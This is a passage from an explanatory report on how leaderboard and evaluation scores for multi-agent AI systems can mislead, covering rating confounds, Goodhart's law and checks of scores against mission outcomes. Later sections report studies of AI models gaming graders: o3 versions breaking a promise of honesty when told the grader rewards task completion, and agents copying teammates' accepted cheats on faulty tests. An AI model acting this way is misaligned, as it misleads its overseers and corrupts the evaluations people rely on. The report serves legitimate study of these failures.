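In the Efficient division, almost every game of Secret Mafia contained an error. The five highest-rated agents each played just one game without any.

| Team | TrueSkill | Games | Games won | Games with an error of its own | Games with another player's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 130 | 73.1% | 4 | 129 |
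| Tungsten | 23.8 | 132 | 64.4% | 10 | 131 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 106 | 46.2% | 0 | 105 |
| Phoebus | 12.5 | 122 | 48.4% | 11 | 121 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 6.1 | 132 | 13.6% | 111 | 92 |

One agent accounts for much of this. The entry from Order of the Phoenix made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The game counts for the division's seven agents add up to 133 six-player games, so this entry probably played in nearly all of them, and its rivals could hardly avoid the games it disrupted.

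Under the game's rules, such errors can produce wins. The mafia wins as soon as it has at least as many members as there are other players. After the first night, two mafia members usually face three others. If one of those three submits two invalid votes in a row, the software removes that player and the mafia wins without deceiving anyone. Games that ended through errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

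An agent can gain rating because it is still in the game when others fail. Wang and colleagues call this an error-survival confound, because the leaderboard cannot separate such gains from skill at deception or deduction. They conclude that error survival dominated the Secret Mafia ranking.

Their evidence shows that the ranking is an unreliable measure of social reasoning, but not that it measures only error avoidance. Odyssean made no errors in 106 games and still came third, well behind Tungsten, which made errors in ten games. RLGaming and Tungsten may have played better, or they may have drawn stronger roles and profited more often from other players' mistakes. The obvious check is to compare win rates in games where no player made an error, but there is only one such game per agent.

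### Forfeits in the cleaner games

In2AI, which won the Efficient division's three-game track, won 56.5% of its 69 Codenames games, while the runner-up, STARS, won 40.6% of its 69. Most of this difference came from following the rules about clues. STARS forfeited 17 games through illegal clues, while In2AI forfeited four. Excluding each agent's own forfeits, In2AI won 39 of 65 games (60%) and STARS won 28 of 52 (54%), so the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to 6. Following the rules matters in Codenames, but the smaller gap is better for comparing how well the agents anticipate a partner's interpretation of a clue.

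Colonel Blotto looks much cleaner, with errors in 8.5% of games, and Wang and colleagues treat its ranking as a fairly clear signal of strategy. This is reasonable for the three leading Efficient agents, which forfeited none of their combined 446 games and whose opponents forfeited only six. Further down, the ranking depends heavily on one agent's failures. Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games, 71 of them to the fourth-placed agent, Corleone. Corleone's 39.9% win rate corresponds to 73 wins in 183 games. If each forfeit counted as a win, Corleone won only two of the 112 games that both players finished properly. This is not visible in the low average error rate because the errors were concentrated in games between two agents.

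### TrueSkill against total reward

Wang and colleagues also compared TrueSkill with total reward, the sum of an agent's points over all its games. In Secret Mafia, Efficient agents had positive ratings but total rewards near zero, while Unlimited agents had higher rewards and lower ratings. Matchmaking explains some of this, because an agent matched with equals wins about as often as it loses, so its points cancel out. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to wins agents gained when opponents failed.

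The two divisions also had different opponents. In the Unlimited division, one agent from the team Awu won 77.4% of its games and finished with a rating of −0.1. RLGaming's Efficient agent won 73.1% of its games but finished with a rating of 27.2. The Unlimited pool included baseline agents with fixed ratings, whereas the Efficient agents played in a pool of their own, so the two ratings are not on the same scale.

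Using total reward instead of a rating also biases comparisons between agents, because total reward gives the same credit for beating a weak opponent as for beating a strong one and grows with the number of games. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an agent that wins 60% of its games has a total of 20 after 100 games and 40 after 200.

### Two warning signs and a fixed set of opponents

Wang and colleagues suggest that anyone who runs such a contest check what share of games contain an error and how far games get before an error ends them, measured as the median number of turns divided by the expected length. If more than roughly 30% of games contain an error and the median falls below half the expected length, they advise treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures.

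Both quantities are easy to calculate from logs, but the thresholds come from the same four games they are supposed to sort, so they still need testing on other games. Both quantities also describe a game as a whole. Colonel Blotto passes the first check easily at 8.5%, even though 39% of Corleone's games ended in an opponent's forfeit. Calculating the error rate for each agent and each pair of opponents would have exposed the problem.

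To give future agents more stable competition, Wang and colleagues released a fixed pool of highly rated opponents from the Efficient division that made few errors. It contains three agents for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia. A newcomer plays 198 games on a schedule that balances opponents, seats and roles, and only the newcomer's rating changes. The fixed pool removes a weakness of the open ladder, where agents could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online.

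Two newcomers tested this way have faced the same opposition, so their ratings are easier to compare. The schedule is still small, so the 95% margin on a win rate is about 18 percentage points in Colonel Blotto (30 games) and 10 points in Secret Mafia (96 games). Wang and colleagues estimate that stable ratings need more than 15 active agents, so they describe a Secret Mafia rating from this pool as a local estimate. They recommend reporting the number of clean games and forfeits before the rating.

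### What a shared result hides

In a team game, a rating system has to divide one result among several agents. TrueSkill models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. Suppose a strong agent with a true skill of 35 always plays with a passive agent with a true skill of 15, against pairs of average agents with a true skill of 25 each. Each team's skills add up to 50, so each team wins half the time. Two average partners would get the same results, so if the strong and passive agents started with the same rating, TrueSkill will rate them equally.

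Changing partners shows the difference between the strong agent and the passive one. With TrueSkill's standard settings and no draws, the strong agent and an average partner would win about 88% of their games against an average pair, while the passive agent and an average partner would win about 12%. A contest with fixed teams can't show this difference, however many games it runs.

Adding up teammates' skills is also a crude model of teamwork. In *AgentWorld*, even a very skilled wizard cannot make a staff until teammates supply the sticks. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on games from a test version of the video game Halo 2. TrueSkill was better at identifying close matches in games between individual players, but not in games between teams of four. They suspected that adding up skills was the wrong model for the team games because most of them were capture-the-flag.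 A later version, *TrueSkill 2* (2018), also uses information such as each player's kills and tendency to quit. It correctly predicted 68% of past Halo 5 matches, compared with 52% for the original. An activity measure can therefore improve a rating if the rating's designers check it against results.

The MindGames records also don't separate a partner's illegal clues from an opponent's. Of In2AI's 69 Codenames games, 31 had no errors, four had an illegal clue by In2AI, and 34 had an illegal clue that the records attribute to an opponent. These categories cover all 69 games, so any illegal clue by In2AI's partner must be counted among the 34, even though it would have made In2AI lose the game, while an opponent's would have made In2AI win.

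*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal partners by filling every seat on a team with the same model. The study tested ten models on 22 social games, with a schedule that balances opponents and sides. The ratings therefore describe teams of identical agents, so they may not predict how a model works with unfamiliar partners.

Even with balanced opponents, a model's rating can depend on which side it plays, and a single average would not show this. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all models on the Resistance side, 1,296, but only 1,076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar spy rating, 1,050, but the lowest rating on the Resistance side, 603.

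A rating can also depend on luck when an agent wins more often in some roles than in others. One MindGames team reported that its agent's win rate on the villagers' side rose from 16% to 60% during development, while its win rate as a mafia member stayed between 88% and 96%. An agent that wins 90% of its games as mafia and 16% on the villagers' side will win 41% overall if it is mafia in a third of its games, the expected share. If it happens to be mafia in half of them, it will win 53%.

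### How the Concordia contest changed its order

The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 shows how both the population of agents and the ranking method can change who comes first. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the entries of 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and differed only in the software around it. They took part in simulated situations where cooperation is beneficial, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike.

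The organisers varied the other players each agent was tested with. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the agent under test, while in "visitor" scenarios the agent was in the minority among background players. An agent that always joins the strike could do well as a resident, because enough copies would strike to force the boss to raise wages. As a visitor among workers who never strike, it would lose its pay.

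After an evaluation on unfamiliar scenarios, the five agents with the highest Elo ratings and a baseline called the rational agent played each other in a final. Smith and colleagues also reranked the entrants with voting rules, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in head-to-head comparisons. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from the clearest to the closest, skipping any that contradict the order implied by those already accepted.

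| Agent | Elo, evaluation | Copeland, evaluation | Ranked pairs, evaluation | Elo, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4th | 2nd (tied) | 8th | 1st |
| fluffyagent | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| loss aversion agent | 5th | 5th | 5th | 3rd |
| super agent | 3rd | 6th | 1st (tied) | 4th |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16th | 14th (tied) | 14th | 5th |
| megamind | 1st | 1st | 1st (tied) | 6th |

The winner of the final, cgcal, would not have qualified if the organisers had chosen the five finalists by ranked pairs. Megamind ranked first in the evaluation under all three methods but last in the final by Elo, falling from 111 points above the baseline to 26 below it. The voting rules, however, placed it fourth of six in the final.

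Chance may explain some of these changes. Only 24 Elo points separated first and fourth place in the evaluation, so the first-place agent would be expected to beat the fourth about 53% of the time, and Smith and colleagues do not give margins of error for the ratings. But the two stages also measured different things. The evaluation tested agents in a broad set of scenarios, most with cooperative background players, while the final tested them among other strong entrants. For a buyer, the more useful result is the one from the stage whose players more closely resemble the agents the product will meet.

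### Voters who favour their own kind

In some games, the other agents decide who wins. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) built a contest inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. In 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 it played (45%), while an average player would win one in seven.

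Murphy's rating system gives each model a skill number and assumes that

chance of winning = model's skill / sum of the skills of all seven players

GPT-5.5 has a skill of 5.64, and the runner-up, GPT-5.2, has 3.10. The formula adjusts a model's expected win rate for its opponents' skill. GPT-5.5 should win 48% of games against six models with a skill of 1, and 27% against six with a skill of 2.5. But the formula assumes that a model's own skill stays the same whoever else is playing.

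The votes contradict this assumption. An eliminated player was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if the two shared a provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and for Anthropic's it was small enough to be due to chance. The players had anonymous names, so the models may have favoured a familiar style of argument instead of recognising a model from their own provider. Murphy acknowledges that this calls the scoring model into question.

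The effect on any one game is modest. If two of the five voters are also OpenAI models, an OpenAI finalist can expect about 0.3 extra votes. That is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.5's lead, but it could reorder models with similar ratings. Adding more OpenAI models to the pool would also raise the ratings of the OpenAI models already in it.

Murphy counts only the winner of each game, so ratings become precise slowly. Crediting second and third place would extract more information from each game but would also reward survival. An aggressive player may reach the final by eliminating its rivals and then lose because those rivals choose the winner.

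## What happens to a score when people and models optimise it

A score can be invalid from the start, or it can become invalid because people try to raise it. The medicine-delivery leaderboard was invalid from the start, since it ranked the teams in the reverse order of their deliveries before any of them had tuned its behaviour to the points. Suppose instead that, before a leaderboard exists, teams that send more messages complete more missions. Once a leaderboard publishes message counts, developers have a reason to raise them, and they can do so without completing another mission. Comparing scores with outcomes before launch would have shown that the medicine leaderboard was invalid, but the message leaderboard would pass that check and might fail it a year later.

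### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in British monetary policy, writing in 1975 that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, uses his remark to explain how optimisation magnifies small differences between a stated goal and the real one. In 1979 Donald Campbell, who had developed convergent and discriminant validation with Fiske, argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The popular version of Goodhart's remark, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits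 of British universities.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal. Each can affect a team rewarded according to how many messages it sends.

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody changes their behaviour. A team's message count partly reflects useful coordination and partly reflects how wordy its underlying model is. Choosing the team with the most messages therefore partly selects for wordiness, and the winner's mission success will usually be less exceptional than its message count.

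Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the score and the goal. Teams that send 40 messages per mission may do better than teams that send 10, but this doesn't show that a team sending 4,000 would do better still, since its agents may spend most of their steps reading. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

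*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where a measure and a goal are correlated, but changing one may not change the other. For example, a capable model may both write more useful messages and complete more missions. If an operator tells a weaker team to write more, its message count rises but the team becomes no more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbots. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and selecting answers with that grader then produces longer answers of the same quality.

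Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone who understands the rule works against its purpose, such as a developer whose agents confirm every message with another message. According to the 2022 paper, its experiments were unlikely to capture this mechanism because the models were not capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately. The models in the 2026 experiments described below are capable of such manipulation.

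### Choosing the highest scorer

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 50 teams enter a competition, scores and success rates are normally distributed, and the two correlate at 0.3, the figure that the restricted-range calculation gave for a field of close rivals. With both quantities measured in standard deviations from the field's average,

expected success of the winner = correlation × expected score of the winner

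The highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3 between score and mission success, the top scorer's expected success is 0.3 × 2.25, or about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the average team completes 40% of its missions and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a buyer who picks the top scorer can expect it to complete about 47%, while the team that is best at missions would complete about 62%. A randomly chosen rival would beat the top scorer on missions about 31% of the time.

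A larger field makes the winner look more impressive without improving it nearly as much.

| Entrants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

The winner is still better than average in every row, so choosing by this score beats choosing at random, but this result assumes normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Message counts could well have a long tail. If one team in 50 gets stuck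 in a loop and sends 100,000 messages, that failure will put it at the top of the leaderboard.

Luck also raises the winner's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated by how much on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to the benchmark's full size, they found that top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, where two submissions tied for first place with 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. That benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than this estimate.

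Luck of this sort disappears when someone tests the winner on new tasks. The differences in the table above would remain.

### Submitters who choose their best score

Developers can run the same kind of selection privately before they enter a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its data covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could choose to publish only the variant they preferred. The model that emerged from Meta's tests entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

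How much a provider can raise its score by submitting several variants and keeping the best is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is within the margins of error of around 20 points, but a provider allowed to keep the higher score would gain from chance alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

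LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected the larger estimates. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead to winning 64%.

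Much of the disagreement depends on the number of votes. The expected gain from choosing the best of n identical variants is the standard error of one score multiplied by the expected maximum of n standard normal values. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same formula. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points. If the margins around the two identical copies are 95% intervals, they imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would then gain about 21 points. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports a median of 3,464 votes at launch, which supports LMArena's assumption for a typical published score.

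Real variants are neither identical nor independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, note that versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so luck raises the best score less. In their scenarios, 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also compared neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found no statistical support for 391 of 394 claims that one model beat the next, even before allowing for private testing.

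LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that a provider testing many variants may pick one that was lucky or one that is truly better, and argues that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The leaderboard's current policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), follows this reasoning. It lets every provider test several variants privately, subject to capacity, and marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release.

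Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but a model that is "truly better" by this measure is better at winning votes. On a leaderboard that rewards messages, a developer could try 27 configurations of a team and publish the one that sends the most. New runs would confirm its score, but the developer would still have selected for message count instead of mission success.

Training can also improve a model's score on one test much more than its performance on other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

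### Effort moves to whatever earns points

Unlike selection, incentives change what entrants do. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a paper on the economics of pay. Their worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of the results better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher can either drill basic skills, which tests measure, or encourage curiosity, which tests don't measure. Paying teachers for test scores gives them a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and more time drilling.

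In the simplest version, how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, however it is divided between the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then makes an hour there more rewarding than an hour on the unmeasured one, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task. Under a fixed wage, a worker who doesn't mind doing some work is willing to divide it as the employer asks. The employer may therefore do best by paying no bonus, even with a perfectly accurate measure of one task.

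Agents have limited effort too, in the form of steps or tokens. Suppose a team can take 100 steps per mission. A step used to send a message earns 1 point. A step used on the mission raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, and success earns 20 points, so the step earns 0.1 points on average. A team that maximises its score will use all 100 steps on messages and never complete a mission. Mission work would earn more than messages only if the award for success exceeded 200 points. In the medicine-delivery example, an award above 47 points would have put the four teams in the right order, assuming the new award did not change their behaviour.

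The result also depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase both. Messages probably help the mission at first, then compete with it as their number grows. Cutting off communication more than halved the success rate in *AgentWorld*, so a team that never speaks may benefit from a reward for speaking. Once agents have shared what their teammates need, each further message uses up a step.

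### Rewards for parallel work

Moonshot ran into this problem when it trained Kimi K2.5 to split jobs among sub-agents. Its reward formula, given earlier, adds two terms to the task outcome, one for starting sub-agents and one for sub-agents that finish. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains why both were necessary. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the model that divides the job, and kept the sub-agents fixed because a sub-agent can do its part badly when the final answer is right, or well when it is wrong.

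The reward term for starting sub-agents counters what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. Used alone, this term can lead to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the job meaningfully. The report treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works.

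The completion term reduces the reward for spurious parallelism. Suppose one orchestrator starts 40 sub-agents with vague assignments and 10 finish, a finish rate of 25%, while another starts four with clear assignments and all four finish, a rate of 100%. The safeguard is imperfect because a sub-agent with a trivial assignment finishes easily, so Moonshot had good reason to phase out both terms.

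Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, counted in critical steps. At each stage of a run, the count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that work for 20 steps each, the stage counts as 21 critical steps. Adding ten sub-agents that each run for two steps without doing anything useful leaves the count at 21, so it brings no benefit. If the orchestrator instead divides the same 60 steps unevenly, giving one sub-agent 50 and the other two five each, the stage counts as 51. The count therefore rewards an even division of labour, but it excludes the computing power that idle sub-agents use.

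Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, but that does not show how much the completion term contributed. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not disclosed enough about its training data, settings and comparison runs for others to reproduce the result.

Even without spurious parallelism, running more sub-agents does not necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared the average number of sub-agents that models ran at once with their speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A leaderboard that ranked orchestrators by parallel activity would have put Kimi K2.5 first, even though Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate number of sub-agents.

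Zhang's survey describes similar problems with other rewards. When a language model scores the messages in a debate, agents learn to write longer ones. When successful tool calls earn reward, agents make redundant calls. Some training methods counter this by making the reward for a call depend on the final outcome. When the whole team shares a reward, one agent can contribute almost nothing and still receive its share. Zhang also suspects that adding more reward terms gives agents more to exploit, because methods with many terms tend to report smaller improvements over their own baselines. This is only a hypothesis, since the methods use different tasks and baselines.

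### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Many models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do the task, or learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

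*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is sensitive to its grader by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values completing tasks. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring what it was taught its grader rewards, the model is sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues used training rather than instructions because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test.

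They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
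|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest overall. In the early version, both rates were well below the rate before the extra training.

A broader test used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When a conflict did not involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little, so training did not simply make it more responsive to everyone's wishes. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned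 to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions come from a single training run, and OpenAI did not release them publicly. The study did not test leaderboards or teams of agents, but its results make it more plausible that a model's scores rise because it has become better at satisfying graders in general. If a leaderboard's grader gives points for checkpoints, such a model may aim for the checkpoints even when it understands that the operator wants the mission completed.

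### Cheating that spreads through a team

Many automatic graders have flaws that let an agent pass without doing the work. When one agent in a team discovers such a flaw, that can change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

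Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The comparison between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because only the teams' instructions included a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The cheats in the team experiment also came from teammates working on the same problem, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led the rest to cheat anyway. A later experiment avoided this by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record.

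| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat therefore had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of the models may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

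Agents seem to copy a cheat partly because they take its acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents also see in the record a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The timing of a warning also matters. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat, and 82% if it had labeled it accepted.

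Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, however, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record.

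Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. All the tasks were programming problems that no honest solution could pass, which probably makes cheating more tempting than in ordinary work. Still, no one trained the agents further during the experiments or selected them for their scores. A benchmark that shows agents which of their teammates' submissions passed can therefore raise a team's pass rate within a single run without making more of its code correct. Testing the same model alone might give little warning of this.

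## How to test a score against mission outcomes

An evaluator who suspects that a score measures activity rather than mission success can check it with a table that has one row per run. Each row gives the system, the mission, the score with its components, and whether the mission succeeded. The information about success has to come from a source the score doesn't use, such as the clinic's own record of medicine received. That record may contain errors too, but the tests can begin with an imperfect record.

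The first two tests below need only data that most leaderboards already have. The other three usually need new runs.

| Test | What it needs | What to compute | Sign of an invalid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across systems | Each system's average score and success rate | Rank correlation, and the share of close pairs in the wrong order | A correlation clearly below what the score's use requires |
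| Within systems | Successful and failed runs of the same system | How often a success outscores a failure | Half the time or less |
| Probe agents | Agents whose success rate is known in advance | Their places in the ranking | An agent that never succeeds outranks one that does |
| Known steps | Missions or agents made worse in stages | Average score and success rate at each stage | The score stays level while success falls |
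| Held-out missions | Missions that developers have not seen | Correlation between the old and new rankings | The order changes by more than chance explains |

### Comparing scores and success rates across systems

The evaluator ranks the systems by average score and by success rate, takes the difference *d* between each system's two ranks, and calculates

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

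where *n* is the number of systems. (This form assumes no ties.) In the medicine-delivery example, the differences for teams A, C, B and D are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their squares sum to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/60 = −1. If the score includes points for success, as this one does, the evaluator should repeat the calculation without them, because those points build some agreement into the result.

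Four teams can be ordered in 24 ways, so a score unrelated to success would produce an exact reversal about 4% of the time. With so few systems, most correlations are nearly uninformative. The usual approximation for a 95% interval converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3) and converts both ends back. The table shows the result for an observed correlation of 0.5.

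| Systems | 95% interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 13 | −0.07 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

A leaderboard needs at least 16 systems for the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 to exclude zero, and at least 44 for a correlation of 0.3. Running each system on more missions makes its average more precise but doesn't increase the number of systems. An evaluator can add systems by testing several configurations of each model, but these tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of different models.

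*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tests a common way of choosing customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer, another judges the conversation, and developers release the agent with the higher average grade. The paper compares these grades with the outcomes recorded by tau2-bench, which depend mainly on whether a program finds the right entries in the final database. The study covered 25 configurations of 13 models in about 3,700 conversations. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, average grades and success rates had a rank correlation of 0.94.

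Success rates in this field ranged from 28% to 87%, and a range that wide can hide how poorly a score separates similar agents. The evaluator should therefore also count how often the score puts a pair of agents in the wrong order. The judge's grades misordered 0.9% of the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. They misordered 31% of the 87 closer pairs, with an interval from 12% to 50%, and random guessing would misorder 50%. Some of these apparent errors may come from the success rates themselves, which have standard errors of 3 to 6 points. Either way, the grades reliably identify a much worse agent but are of little use for choosing between two similarly good ones.

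### Comparing successful and failed missions within each system

For a single system, the evaluator pairs every successful run with every failed run and calculates the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher score, counting ties as half. This share is the AUC. It is 1 if every success outscores every failure and 0.5 if the score contains no information about success. With 20 successes and 20 failures, chance alone can move it about 0.18 in either direction.

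The result can contradict the comparison across systems. In the medicine-delivery example, a delivery adds 20 points, so a delivered mission outscores a failed one by the same team unless the failed one has at least 20 more activity points. The total is therefore probably a good guide to which of a team's missions succeeded, but it ranks the four teams in exactly the wrong order because activity differs much more between teams than between one team's missions.

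The comparison that matters depends on how the score is used. A buyer chooses between systems, while a developer who trains a system on the score, or keeps the best of several attempts, chooses between runs of one system and needs higher-scoring runs to have better mission outcomes.

*GAUGE* found the opposite disagreement. Bodhwani and colleagues also had a language model rate how satisfied the customer would be, based only on the conversation's text. Across agents, the average rating has a rank correlation of 0.84 with success, calculated from the published averages. For individual conversations, the ratings predicted success no better than chance (AUC 0.49), even though pooling the agents should have raised the AUC, since more successful agents tended to get higher ratings. A developer could use the ratings to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to find the conversations in which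 an agent failed.

Missions also differ in difficulty, which can create a misleading relationship between activity and success. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In 56 runs, success correlated at −0.39 with the number of tokens and −0.36 with the number of steps. They took this as evidence that the language model judging success did not favour long, busy runs.

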